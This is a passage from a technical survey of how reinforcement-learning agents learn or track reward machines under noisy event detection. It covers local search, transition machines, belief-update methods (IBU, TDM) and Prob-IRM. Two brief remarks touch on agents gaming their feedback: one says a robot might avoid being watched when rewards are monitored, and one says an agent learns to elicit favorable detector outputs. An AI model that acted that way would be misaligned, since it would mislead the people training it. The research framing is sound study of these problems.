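Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these two methods with two exact solvers on 120 search problems, using between 1,000 and a million steps of experience and allowing ten minutes each. Local search with restarts found the best machine, sometimes in a tie, on 85 problems, and tabu search did so on 28. Of the exact solvers, constraint programming did so on 60 and mixed integer programming on 38. The exact solvers can prove that a machine is optimal, and constraint programming usually did best on small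 datasets, but both fell behind as the data grew. With a million steps, a simple Python version of local search running on 62 parallel workers took under two and a half minutes in every domain.

That time depends heavily on the number of events. Each extra proposition can double the number of possible labels, and the neighbourhood grows with the number of labels that occur. The researchers expect evaluating every neighbour to sometimes be impractical.

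### When the agent replaces its machine

The agent starts with 200,000 random steps, and the program finds a first machine from those traces. The agent then learns a policy over pairs of observation and machine state, as it would with a given machine. If a label appears that is not in N(u, σ), and so was impossible under the machine, the agent adds the current trace to its data and searches again. It switches only if the new machine has a lower objective value, and then it relearns its policy from scratch.

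The counterfactual updates described earlier are safe only when the machine state has no influence on the environment. They need a correction in the cookie domain, where the machine state contains facts about the world. If the agent enters the green room and sees a cookie, replaying that step in u₀ would teach it that cookies appear without anyone pressing the button. The agent therefore updates a machine state only if it has seen the new label come next in that state before. This doesn't fully solve the problem. In the invisible force example, the agent would still mix up the two cases because the same labels can follow whether the force is on or off.

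### Results against recurrent policies

The researchers trained two versions of their agent. One used double DQN (DDQN), a deep form of Q-learning, with the machine state as an extra input. The other used the deep version of QRM with the corrected replay. Three of the four baselines were PPO and two similar algorithms, A3C and ACER, each with a long short-term memory. The fourth was a DDQN agent that received the last ten observations. Every baseline also received the labelling function's output, so it had the same event detectors as the researchers' agent.

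The plots show the best result of any baseline run at each point in training but the median of 30 runs for the new method, which favours the baselines. Even so, no baseline made much progress in any domain, though all did better than random behaviour. Agents with learned reward machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a near-optimal one in the symbol domain. In the two-key domain, the QRM version ended with considerably better policies than the DDQN version. QRM also generally learned faster, but it was less stable when tabu search found the machine, probably because it relies more on the machine being correct.

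These results leave open whether recurrent policies can learn such tasks. The researchers varied the size of the memory, the learning rate and one other setting for two of the algorithms, but better-tuned recurrent policies might have done better, given what Ni and colleagues later found about careless tuning.

The 2019 paper also checked the learned machines directly by comparing their loss on the training traces with that of a handmade perfect machine. In most runs, the learned machine's loss was no higher, which meant that either it was also perfect or the traces were still missing something the agent would run into later.

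A perfect reward machine does not guarantee a good policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave both versions of the agent the same handmade seven-state machine for the two-key domain. After a million training steps, the QRM agent finished in 83 steps and the DDQN agent in 102. The DDQN agent repeatedly went in and out of an empty room before trying the other one. Earlier in training, it had also spent a long time pushing against the second door without a key. The researchers attribute this to DDQN using one network for the whole task, so a reward for reaching the coffee raises its estimates for being near the coffee at every stage, even when the door is locked. QRM has a separate network for "carrying a key, one door left", which has a simpler task to learn.

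### Separate machines for hidden dynamics and rewards

Learning one machine for everything forces the search to use an indirect score, because the smallest machine that explains the rewards may leave out information the agent needs. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) avoids this by learning two machines. The reward machine predicts rewards, and the transition machine has the same structure but outputs the next observation.

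In one example, an agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. Sitting down before visiting the toilet ends the episode without a reward. The agent sees only which area it is in. The smallest correct reward machine has two states, for "has visited the toilet" and "has not". It does not track the key, because the key affects the reward only by opening the door. The transition machine does track it. Moving up from the corridor takes the agent into the locked room if it has the key and leaves it in the corridor if it does not, so predicting the next observation requires separate states for the two cases. The agent chooses its actions based on its observation and the current states of both machines.

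The smallest machine of each type is now the right one to look for, and standard methods for learning finite-state machines can find it. The algorithm starts with a tree that gives every distinct sequence of labels its own state. This tree reproduces the data but cannot predict outputs for new sequences. The algorithm then merges pairs of states unless the traces show that the same observation and action led to different outputs in the two states. Merging two states can force their successors to merge, so the algorithm checks those merges too. If the traces cover every state and transition and contain enough evidence to tell all the states apart, the result is the smallest correct machine.

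The order of learning matters too. Suppose the agent gets its reward on entering the locked room. Because of the door, moving up from the corridor is only sometimes rewarded, so the reward wrongly appears to depend on history. Wu and colleagues therefore learn the transition machine first and add its state to every observation before learning the reward machine.

They compared their run times on small grids with those of two earlier methods, one using hidden Markov models and the other the integer program by Hyde and Santos described below.

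| Grid | Task phases | Wu and colleagues | Hidden Markov model | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 3 | 1.3 s | 104 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 by 4 | 4 | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5 by 5 | 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

They left out the local search of Toro Icarte and colleagues, on the grounds that its run time and quality depend on its settings.

A larger test used a randomly generated 25-by-25 grid with five labelled positions. A hidden transition machine determined which of those positions the agent could enter, and a hidden reward machine determined the rewards they gave. From 1,000 traces, the method inferred a transition machine with 7 states and a reward machine with 2 in 412 seconds. From 10,000 traces, it inferred machines of the same sizes in 4,175 seconds, about ten times as long. A Q-learning agent that used both machines then converged to an optimal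 policy.

When the researchers left the transition machine's state out of the observations, the reward machine grew to 218 states with 1,000 traces and to 15 with 10,000. They also had to delete the uninformative steps, on which no event occurred. When they kept those steps, learning from the 1,000 traces was still unfinished after 48 hours.

The method works only in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. This excludes the cookie domain, where moves sometimes fail and the cookie's location is random.

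### Learning the events as well

Wu and colleagues, like Toro Icarte and colleagues, still start from named events. Earlier neural reward machines learned to recognise events, but a person had to supply the reward machine. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) replaces the labelling function with a neural network and trains it together with the reward machine.

At each step, the network takes the raw observation and outputs a probability pₜ(j) for each of a fixed number of symbols. Each symbol j has a learned matrix Tⱼ with the probabilities of moving between machine states. The model keeps a row of probabilities qₜ over machine states and updates it by

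qₜ = Σⱼ pₜ(j) · qₜ₋₁Tⱼ

Suppose "no coffee yet" had a probability of 1, and the network now gives the coffee symbol a probability of 0.8. If the learned transitions match those of the coffee task's reward machine, the model then gives "coffee in hand" a probability of 0.8 and "no coffee yet" 0.2. Another learned matrix converts these probabilities into a predicted reward. Since every step is differentiable, standard gradient training can adjust all the parts at once so that the predicted rewards match those the agent received. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the trained model behaves more like an ordinary reward machine.

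The tests used eight navigation tasks, such as visiting items in any order or in sequence, and half of them included items to avoid. The agent saw either its coordinates or a 64-by-64 image of the grid. Over five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward than a recurrent network trained with the same algorithm. The gap was widest on tasks with items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili think this is because touching a forbidden item brings an immediate penalty, which makes its cause easier to learn. The method did about as well with images as with coordinates, and allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference.

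In these tasks the agent could always see where it was, and only its progress was hidden, so training the machine on rewards alone makes sense. In the cookie domain the same training could fail, because a machine that remembers nothing about the cookie's location can still predict every reward.

### Recovering a hidden machine from rewards or behaviour

*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) also works without named events. Its method looks for conflicts, which are identical steps (s, a, s′) that gave different rewards. An integer program then assigns a machine state to every point in the conflicting episodes so that no conflict remains, using as few machine states and state-changing steps as possible. The method starts with two machine states and adds another whenever the program finds no solution.

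Agents using this method learned to act optimally on all four tasks in the office gridworld. Total solving time was about 0.1 seconds for coffee, 0.6 seconds for mail, 4,200 seconds for coffee and mail together, and 12,000 seconds for the patrol. Intermediate rewards made solving much faster. In a simulated kitchen where the agent cooks, eats and leaves, the program took 4.4 seconds on average when each stage had its own reward and 1,103 seconds when the agent received the same total only at the end. With washing-up added, it took 154 seconds with intermediate rewards; without them, the researchers gave up after 100,000 seconds.

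Hyde and Santos assume that the same history always gives the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* removes that assumption with a constraint-based learner that finds the smallest machine whose rewards can vary at random.

The method in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* learns a reward machine from an expert's behaviour, without using rewards. It requires the probability of each expert action after each sequence of states. If the expert behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, the machine must have been in different states. A logic solver looks for a machine and a labelling of the cells that are consistent with all such pairs of histories. On a 4-by-4 grid, the method recovered the order of a four-room patrol and which cells belonged to each room.

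The grid for that patrol had only 16 cells, but considering every history of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The researchers then had the program choose which pairs of histories to ask about, looking for those on which about half of the remaining candidate machines disagreed. That cut the number of pairs to about 292,000 and the average run time from 7,186 seconds to 3,545.

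### What a person still supplies, and whether the answer is unique

All of these methods need something to be specified or assumed in advance. Those that need less information about events from a person rely more on other assumptions.

| Method | What it is given | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | event detectors, a maximum number of states | detectors must be reliable |
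| Wu and colleagues | event detectors | deterministic environment |
| Dewidar and Umili | the true number of symbols | only the reward depends on history |
| Hyde and Santos | nothing about events | discrete states and actions, noise-free rewards |
| *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* | an expert's policy, a model of the environment | discrete states and actions |

Krug and Neider take a middle approach: a person supplies either the possible formulas or templates whose numbers the solver fills in. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that choosing the detectors may be an obstacle to using their method. They leave open how to handle noisy detectors, a problem that Parac and colleagues address.

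A learned machine is also rarely the only one that fits. The patrol experiment returned 36 solutions, which were all the possible renamings of one machine's states and labels. Other machines differ in more than their names but produce the same behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) calls two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal policies look the same to an observer who sees the environment's states, the labels and the actions, but not the machine states. More observation cannot distinguish such machines, so the paper defines the minimal machine as the one with the fewest states among them. The 25-by-25 grid may be a similar case. Its hidden reward machine had three states and the method found two, either because two were enough to predict every reward in that grid or because the traces lacked the evidence for a third.

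In the office's coffee-and-mail task, Hyde and Santos found that in some runs the agent settled on one order for collecting the two items and never learned that the other works too. The learned machines had about 3.2 states on average, while the full task has four unfinished stages. These agents still earned the maximum reward, but a person who read the task off one of the smaller machines could wrongly conclude that the order mattered.

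## Gold mining, traffic light and kitchen: acting on a belief about progress

An agent that learns its own reward machine still has to detect events correctly, because it builds the machine from its record of them. Li and colleagues instead studied agents that are given a correct reward machine, and so know the task, but can't be sure which events have happened. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, gives the example of an autonomous car that gets a penalty for driving through a red light but has slush covering its camera lens. A car that can't tell whether the light was red doesn't know which state the reward machine is in.

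### A known task with uncertain events

Li and colleagues define a noisy reward machine environment as having four parts: an environment, a reward machine, the true labelling function L and an abstraction model M. The agent can't access L, so it uses M instead. M takes the history hₜ of observations and actions and estimates something relevant to the task, such as which propositions hold.

The rewards still depend on the true labels. A robot that delivers a worthless rock earns nothing, regardless of its detector's output. The agent receives these rewards during training, so someone must evaluate the true labels then, for instance in a simulator. After training, the policy uses only its observations and the output of M.

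In Li and colleagues' running example, a robot on a 4-by-4 grid has to dig up gold and take it to a depot in the bottom-left corner. Arriving at the depot ends the episode, with a reward of 1 if the robot has gold and 0 if it doesn't. All four cells in the right-hand column contain gold. Two cells in the second column contain iron pyrite, which looks like gold but is worthless. The robot's abstraction model assigns each cell a probability of containing gold: 0.8 for each of the four gold cells, 0.6 and 0.3 for the two pyrite cells, and 0 elsewhere. Every move costs 0.02, while digging is free.

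If the robot had the true labels, it could simply dig until the machine reaches "has gold" and then go to the depot. Without them, it never finds out during an episode whether a dig succeeded.

### What the agent loses without the true labels

Li and colleagues prove three theorems about this setting. The first is the equivalence to a POMDP mentioned earlier, in which each state is a pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state. Action a leads from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with probability

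p(s′ | s, a) · 1[δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) = u′]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The observation depends only on the environment state, so the agent never reads u directly. "Equivalent" means that each policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that behaves identically after the same history and earns the same expected return. Any method for POMDPs can therefore be used here, including a recurrent policy, but a general method makes no use of the known machine.

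The abstraction model is not part of this POMDP. According to the second theorem, changing the abstraction model does not change the optimal behaviour. The model computes its output from the history, which the agent already has, so any policy that uses the output has an equivalent that uses only the history. A good abstraction model can still make the optimal policy much easier to learn.

The third theorem is that seeing the true labels can change the optimal behaviour only in a POMDP. The proof uses a world that starts in one of two states with equal probability and stays there, and every observation is the same. One action gives a reward of 1 per step in the first state, and another gives a reward of 1 per step in the second. An agent without labels can only guess, and averages a reward of 1/2 per step. If a proposition holds only in the first state, an agent that sees the labels knows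 the state after one step and gets a reward of 1 on every step afterwards.

The gold grid is an MDP, since the robot sees its position and the contents of the cells never change. With enough training, the robot could learn which cells give a reward.

### Three ways to estimate the machine state

Li and colleagues split the agent into two modules. An inference module turns the abstraction model's outputs into a belief ũₜ, which assigns a probability ũₜ[u] to each machine state u. A policy π(a | hₜ, ũₜ) then chooses the action. The ideal belief is Pr(uₜ | hₜ), the probability of each machine state given everything the agent has observed. The paper compares three inference methods.

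Naive tracking treats the detector as if it were always right. The abstraction model outputs a single set of propositions, and the agent feeds it to the machine:

ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ))

In the gold grid, the model labels a cell as gold if it assigns gold a probability of at least 50%. This label is correct for every cell except a pyrite cell to which the model assigns a 0.6 probability of gold. If the robot digs there, that one wrong label changes its estimate to "has gold", and the estimate stays wrong until the robot reaches the depot.

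Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps probabilities instead. The abstraction model gives a probability M(hₜ)[σ] for every possible set of propositions σ, and the agent computes

ũₜ[u] = Σ 1[δᵤ(u′, σ) = u] · ũₜ₋₁[u′] · M(hₜ)[σ]

where the sum runs over all previous machine states u′ and all sets σ. Each term is the probability of having been in u′ and then seen events that lead to u.

This way of handling uncertainty can go badly wrong. Suppose the robot digs in the pyrite cell, which it believes contains gold with probability 0.3. Its belief in "has gold" becomes 0.3. If it digs there again, the formula keeps that 0.3 and adds 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, which gives 0.51. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.

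| Digs in the same cell | Belief under IBU | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so the second dig has the same result as the first and should leave the belief at 0.3. IBU treats each dig as a new draw with a 30% chance. It therefore counts correlated evidence as independent, and the error grows the longer the agent continues.

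Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) avoids adding up separate predictions. Its abstraction model takes the whole history and outputs a distribution over machine states, which the agent uses as it is:

ũₜ = M(hₜ)

This moves the difficulty to the abstraction model, which has to learn how events at different times are connected. The model can be a recurrent network trained on histories and the true machine states. For the gold grid, the researchers instead used a simple rule that updates the belief only on the first dig in each cell. Ten digs in the 0.3 cell then leave the belief at 0.3, while digging once in each of two 0.8 cells raises it to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Earlier work on small grids used similar rules. Such rules don't scale to camera images, where the agent may never see exactly the same view twice and has to recognise that two similar views show the same thing.

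### Whether a perfect detector would help

The researchers call an inference method consistent if some ideal abstraction model would make it output exactly Pr(uₜ | hₜ) after every history. In an MDP, all three methods are consistent, since the history determines the labels and an ideal model could output them without error. In a POMDP, only TDM is guaranteed to be consistent, because its ideal model can output the correct belief directly.

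Naive tracking fails because it always outputs a single machine state. If the history leaves two states equally likely, it cannot assign a belief of one half to each, whatever abstraction model it uses.

IBU fails for a less obvious reason, which the coffee task illustrates. Suppose the dispenser is empty half the time and the cup has a lid. After the agent visits the dispenser, the correct belief in "coffee in hand" is 0.5. The agent then lifts the lid and sees an empty cup, so the correct belief drops to 0. But IBU can only update its belief about what is happening now, and can't revise its belief about what happened earlier. It moves probability only along the machine's transitions, and the machine has no transition from "coffee in hand" back to "no coffee yet", so the belief can't fall below 0.5 whatever the detector reports about the cup.

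Consistency is a weak guarantee because it only describes what a method could do with an ideal model. Naive tracking and IBU are both consistent in the gold grid, yet both give wrong beliefs when they use the robot's imperfect model.

### A road, a kitchen and a robot car

Li and colleagues also tested the methods on three harder tasks. Traffic Light and Kitchen use image observations in MiniGrid, the gridworld library from the key-and-door experiment.

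In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to pick up a package and returns home, earning a reward of 1 for each stage. A traffic light on the way stays green or red for random lengths of time, with one step of yellow as a warning. If the agent runs a red light, it gets the penalty only when it arrives home. The agent can drive forwards or backwards, wait, or make a U-turn. Its camera faces forwards, so when it enters the intersection in reverse, it can't see the light and doesn't know whether it has run a red light.

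In Kitchen, a cleaning agent starts in the foyer of a house. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving once the dishes are washed, the stove is wiped and the trash is emptied. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3, independently of the others, so the kitchen is already clean in 1 of 27 episodes. The agent can't see the state of the kitchen until it goes in. It loses 0.05 for opening the door and 0.05 for each chore it does.

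Colour Matching is a continuous task with a simulated robot car. The car receives the name of one of 18 colours and has to touch the pillar of that colour, avoid the other two pillars, and then enter a portal. It earns a reward of 1 for touching the right pillar and 1 for entering the portal, and loses 0.2 for touching a wrong pillar. To pick the right pillar reliably, it must learn which colour values each name refers to.

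For each of these tasks, the researchers collected 2,000 episodes from a randomly acting agent and labelled them with the true propositions and machine states. That came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They trained neural networks on this data as abstraction models, so every inference method learned from the same information. Tests on separate episodes confirmed that the networks were unreliable about important propositions, such as whether the agent had run a red light.

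Two other agents served as comparisons. One saw the true labels, so its performance sets an upper bound. The other, which was recurrent PPO in the three harder tasks, had a memory but no reward machine or abstraction model. The researchers trained each agent in 8 separate runs.

### How the agents behaved

TDM learned about as fast as the agent with true labels in all four tasks and reached similar final performance. How well naive tracking and IBU performed depended on the task.

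| Task | Naive tracking | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | often digs in the 0.6 pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | faces the light and waits for green | faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | goes in and does the chores |
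| Colour Matching | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy |

In Traffic Light, the light is red less than half the time when the agent reverses through it, so naive tracking always estimates that the agent has not run a red light. Reversing is faster, and the penalty arrives much later, when the estimated machine state records no violation to explain it. IBU avoids this problem because it can represent a moderate chance of a violation.

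In Kitchen, IBU makes the same error as in the gold grid. From the foyer, the detector correctly gives each chore a 1/3 chance of already being done. IBU treats every time step as a new chance, so after t steps its belief that a given chore has been done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is 98%, although the agent hasn't moved any closer to the kitchen. The agent ends up waiting outside the kitchen because it believes the chores are done.

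Naive tracking succeeded in Kitchen partly by luck. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of already being done at the start, which naive tracking rounds down to "not done". It therefore starts by assuming that every chore remains, so going inside looks worthwhile. If the chance had been 2/3, the same rounding would have made the kitchen appear clean from the start.

In the gold grid, TDM hedges by trying several of the four cells on the right. This is reasonable if the robot relies on its detector, which gives each of those cells only a 0.8 chance of containing gold. All four do contain gold, so a single dig there would have been enough, and each extra move carries a penalty of 0.02.

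The training rewards were correct in all of these cases, so an agent gained nothing from a wrong belief itself. The belief is only an input to the policy, and a wrong one does harm by making different situations look alike. For example, a dirty kitchen that the agent has waited outside for a while can look the same to the policy as a clean one.

Li and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the beliefs directly, as the average log probability each method gave to the true machine state. TDM was the most accurate in every task, on 100 test episodes per task from an agent acting randomly. In Colour Matching, the other methods learned good policies despite less accurate beliefs. The researchers think this is because the detectors' outputs are most uncertain when the car is right at the distance that counts as touching a pillar. A trained car can drive closer and remove the uncertainty, while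 a car that moves randomly often stays near the boundary.

### Why memory alone was not enough

Recurrent PPO made little progress in any of the three harder tasks. In the gold grid, a Q-learning agent that kept a record of where it had dug did no better. The researchers conclude that these agents failed because they did not use the structure of the task.

That is only part of the explanation, because the TDM agent also had 2,000 labelled episodes that recurrent PPO never received. In the two MiniGrid tasks, the network that predicted the machine state had the same type of encoder and the same gated memory as the policy, so a network of this design could track progress when trained on the correct machine state at every step. Recurrent PPO had to learn what to remember from a few rewards, some of which came long after the events that caused them.

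The researchers probably made this harder by passing learning signals back through only four steps of memory. That can be enough for a network that gets a correct label at every step, since it only needs to learn how the machine state changes from one step to the next. It helps much less when an agent has to connect a penalty at home with a red light many steps earlier. The tasks may still be too hard for recurrent PPO when the signals pass back through more steps, but the experiment doesn't test this.

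### The price of the best method

TDM needs an abstraction model that predicts the states of one particular reward machine. If the designer changes the task, for instance by adding a fourth chore, the machine changes and the model needs new training data. Naive tracking and IBU use detectors for individual events, so a detector for "the dishes are clean" can be reused in any task that involves clean dishes.

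In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the abstraction models also had more than 2,000 episodes of labelled data, because they continued to train on data from the learning agent throughout reinforcement learning. The aim was to show that the uncertainty remains even with almost unlimited data, but it means the results for these two tasks don't show how well TDM would do with 2,000 labelled episodes alone.

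Data for some machine states is hard to collect. A random driver may run plenty of red lights in a gridworld, but rare events in real tasks may hardly appear in the training data. Li and colleagues warn that TDM could then perform poorly after deployment. They also say that future work should relax the assumption that true rewards are available during training. These rewards are easy to provide in a simulator, but for a real robot, someone must check whether each task was really completed, at least until training ends.

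### Vision-language models as event detectors

A pretrained model that can answer questions about images might remove the need to train a detector. Li and colleagues tried this in Traffic Light with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They showed it a picture of the road and asked for the colour of the cell containing the agent. Using its answers, naive tracking and IBU estimated the machine state nearly as accurately as they did with a detector trained on true labels. The researchers tested this on recorded episodes and did not train a policy with GPT-4o. The question was also easy, and even a perfect answer can't reveal the colour of a light outside the camera's view.

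In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) used a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, to label recorded images one proposition at a time, and trained a small, fast network to reproduce the model's labels. The policies then learned mostly from recorded episodes that contained no rewards. The method can also generate the reward machine from a plain-language description, but the researchers used machines written by experts for the policy experiments.

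Their belief update takes into account how often the detector is wrong and which labels are plausible. Let L̃ be the label that the detector reports and L the true one. The weight for moving from machine state u to u′ is

C[u, u′, L̃] = Σ P(L | u) · 1[δᵤ(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L)

summed over all possible true labels L. The term P(L | u) is the chance of each true label in machine state u, and P(L̃ | L) comes from the detector's measured error rates. The new belief in u′ is the sum of ũₜ₋₁[u] · C[u, u′, L̃] over all u, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

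In one example, an agent has to reach a red object on an 8-by-8 grid with six objects, each of which has a colour and a shape. The detector finds 90% of the propositions that hold and wrongly reports 5% of those that don't. If it reports "red" but no shape, the report must contain an error, because every red object has a shape. The most likely explanation is that the cell is empty and "red" is a false alarm, so the belief that the agent has not reached a red object stays at 0.94. If the detector reports both "red" and "circle", each label makes the other more credible, and the belief that the agent has reached a red object rises to 0.84. Naive tracking would have counted both cases as success.

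Parac and Ardon compared this structured belief with naive tracking, a version of IBU, and true labels. On the 8-by-8 grid and in a 3D room with objects to pick up, the detector was so accurate that all the methods did about equally well. The methods differed when controlling a simulated robot arm that handles a drawer, a window and a cube. The table gives success rates, averaged over five runs.

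| Task | Naive tracking | IBU | Structured belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The detector judged correctly whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images, while always answering "no" would have been right in 64%. The structured belief could make up for this because its machine also tracked whether the window was unlocked, which the detector recognised 97% of the time, and a locked window can't be opened. Naive tracking and IBU used simpler machines without these extra states, so differences in their results reflect the added knowledge as well as the update rule. The training algorithm also mattered, as the structured belief reached 0.92 on closing and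 locking with a different one.

In another test, the researchers flipped each correct label on the 8-by-8 grid at random with a fixed probability. The agent had to visit all six objects in a set order of colours. With 2% of labels flipped, naive tracking had the wrong machine state at some point in 46% of episodes. Its success rate fell to 0.55, compared with 0.79 for the structured belief, and IBU never succeeded. On a task with objects to avoid, however, IBU did better than naive tracking at the same noise level, with 0.75 against 0.70.

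The structured belief needs estimates of the detector's error rates, which came from a small set of episodes with true labels. These estimates don't have to be exact. Assuming half the true error rate did no harm, and assuming double the rate reduced success only slightly when 2% of labels were flipped. But when 5% were flipped, assuming double the rate reduced success from 0.52 to 0.

The update still assumes that errors at different steps are independent, given the true labels. The random flips satisfied this assumption by design. A detector that makes the same mistake every time it looks at the same object could mislead the agent, much as repeated digging does in the gold grid.

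Parac and Ardon also found a way to train without true rewards. At each step, their method uses the agent's belief to estimate how much reward it has earned so far, then gives it the change since the previous step. If success is worth 1 and the belief in success rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent receives 0.7. If later evidence lowers the belief to 0.5, it loses 0.3. When the belief is certain at every step, this equals the machine's ordinary reward. The drawback is that the agent learns to get favorable outputs from its detectors, so their errors now affect the reward as well as the policy's input.

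The same approach extends to shaping. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents on instructions in temporal logic, assumes correct labels, as most such work does. It leaves open how to compute a shaping potential when the machine state is uncertain, but suggests averaging over the belief, as Parac and Ardon do in their method. Parac and colleagues study the further problem of learning the machine itself from noisy events.

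### When the reward itself is hidden

A separate line of research drops the assumption that the agent always sees its reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name, in which a second process, called the monitor, determines whether the agent sees the reward at each step. A household robot, for example, may get feedback only when its owner is home. Spilling water is just as bad when nobody is watching, so the robot should not treat missing feedback as a reward of zero, or avoid being watched. Getting feedback may also carry a penalty. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent must press a button that reduces its reward to see what its actions earn, although the best policy, once learned, never presses the button. Some rewards may stay hidden forever, and *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov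 Decision Processes* (2025) defines a worst-case standard of optimal behaviour for that situation. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2026), Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a neural network to predict the missing rewards of a plant-watering robot on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot learned near-optimal behaviour even in some cases where an agent that learned about each state separately could not have determined what was best. But the network sometimes generalized incorrectly, so the researchers added a method that makes the robot more cautious when its reward predictions are uncertain.

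## Coffee delivery with faulty sensors: learning the specification from unreliable events

Toro Icarte and colleagues had agents learn a reward machine with reliable event detectors, and Li and colleagues gave agents unreliable detectors but a correct machine. Parac and colleagues gave agents neither reliable detectors nor a correct machine. With their method, Prob-IRM (probabilistic induction of reward machines), an agent has to work out the task from a partly wrong record of events while learning a policy for it.

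### What a coffee alarm is worth

The agent has one yes-or-no sensor for each proposition. A sensor's sensitivity is the probability that it reports an event that happened, and its specificity is the probability that it reports no event when none happened. In the researchers' example, both are 99%. The 12-by-9 grid contains two coffee machines and one office.

When the coffee sensor goes off, there is only a 65% chance that the agent is at a coffee machine. Suppose the agent makes 10,800 visits to cells, spread evenly over the grid. It is at a coffee machine on 200 of them, and the sensor reports 198. On the other 10,600 visits there is no coffee, but the sensor still goes off 1% of the time, which makes 106 false alarms. So 198 of the 304 alarms are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

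P(coffee | alarm) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

An alarm from an equally good office sensor is correct only about 48% of the time, because there is just one office. Silence is much more reliable, since the chance of coffee is about 0.02% when the coffee sensor gives no alarm.

These figures assume the agent is equally likely to be in any cell. A trained agent that walks straight to the coffee machine is there far more often, so its alarms are more likely to be correct than the formula implies. Prob-IRM doesn't adjust for this, because its sensor model stays fixed.

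The experiments describe a sensor by its "sensor confidence", the chance that its alarm is real. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that sensitivity and specificity are not very informative by themselves, since their effect depends on how common the event is. For coffee on this grid, even a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%. The 99% sensor in the example would be noisier than any in the main experiments.

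### Turning one noisy record into several possible traces

After an episode the agent has a noisy trace, which gives a probability for every proposition at every step. The program that learns machines needs definite events, so Prob-IRM samples ten definite traces from each noisy one. At each step it includes each proposition with the probability the sensor model assigns it. It then deletes empty steps and consecutive repeats.

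Suppose an agent with a perfect office sensor and a coffee sensor of confidence 0.8 delivers coffee. On average, eight of the ten samples read "coffee, office" and two read only "office". The agent knows for certain that the episode succeeded, so all ten become examples of success. Trips to the office without coffee also read "office" but are examples of an unfinished task, so the traces contradict each other.

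The researchers also considered keeping only the most likely version of each noisy trace, weighted by its certainty. They rejected this in 2024 because the learner would never receive the other versions.

Prob-IRM adds the beginnings of finished traces as examples of unfinished ones, which show the learner that "coffee" alone doesn't complete the task. Once the agent has a machine, Prob-IRM also generates examples from the paths through that machine. A trained policy keeps taking the same route, so without these generated examples, valid traces from other routes would become rare enough to look like noise. The generated examples sped up learning considerably on the hardest water-world task at a confidence of 0.8.

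### Letting the machine get some traces wrong

Prob-IRM passes its examples to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system that searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. Here the rules describe a reward machine by specifying which states have a transition between them and which propositions must be true or false for the machine to take it.

This builds on ISA, a method designed for perfect sensors and described in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020). ISA also uses ILASP, but it finds the smallest machine that classifies every trace correctly, and searches again whenever a new trace contradicts the current machine. In noise-free tests, its agents earned about as much as agents with handcrafted machines. With faulty sensors, however, ISA tries to fit the machine to every false alarm, and a pair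 of contradictory traces like those above leaves it with no solution.

Prob-IRM instead gives each example a penalty and looks for the machine with the lowest score:

score = length of the rules + total penalty of the examples the machine gets wrong

Before scaling, the penalty for an example is

(1/n) · (k + 0.25 · m)

where k is how often the trace came up in sampling, m is how often the program generated it from an existing machine, and n is the number of examples with the same kind of ending. A trace that came up eight times therefore counts four times as much as one that came up twice.

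Dividing by n stops the most common kind of ending from dominating. An agent that moves at random breaks decorations much more often than it delivers coffee. Without this correction, the first machine the agent learned in the coffee task captured only the rule to avoid decorations.

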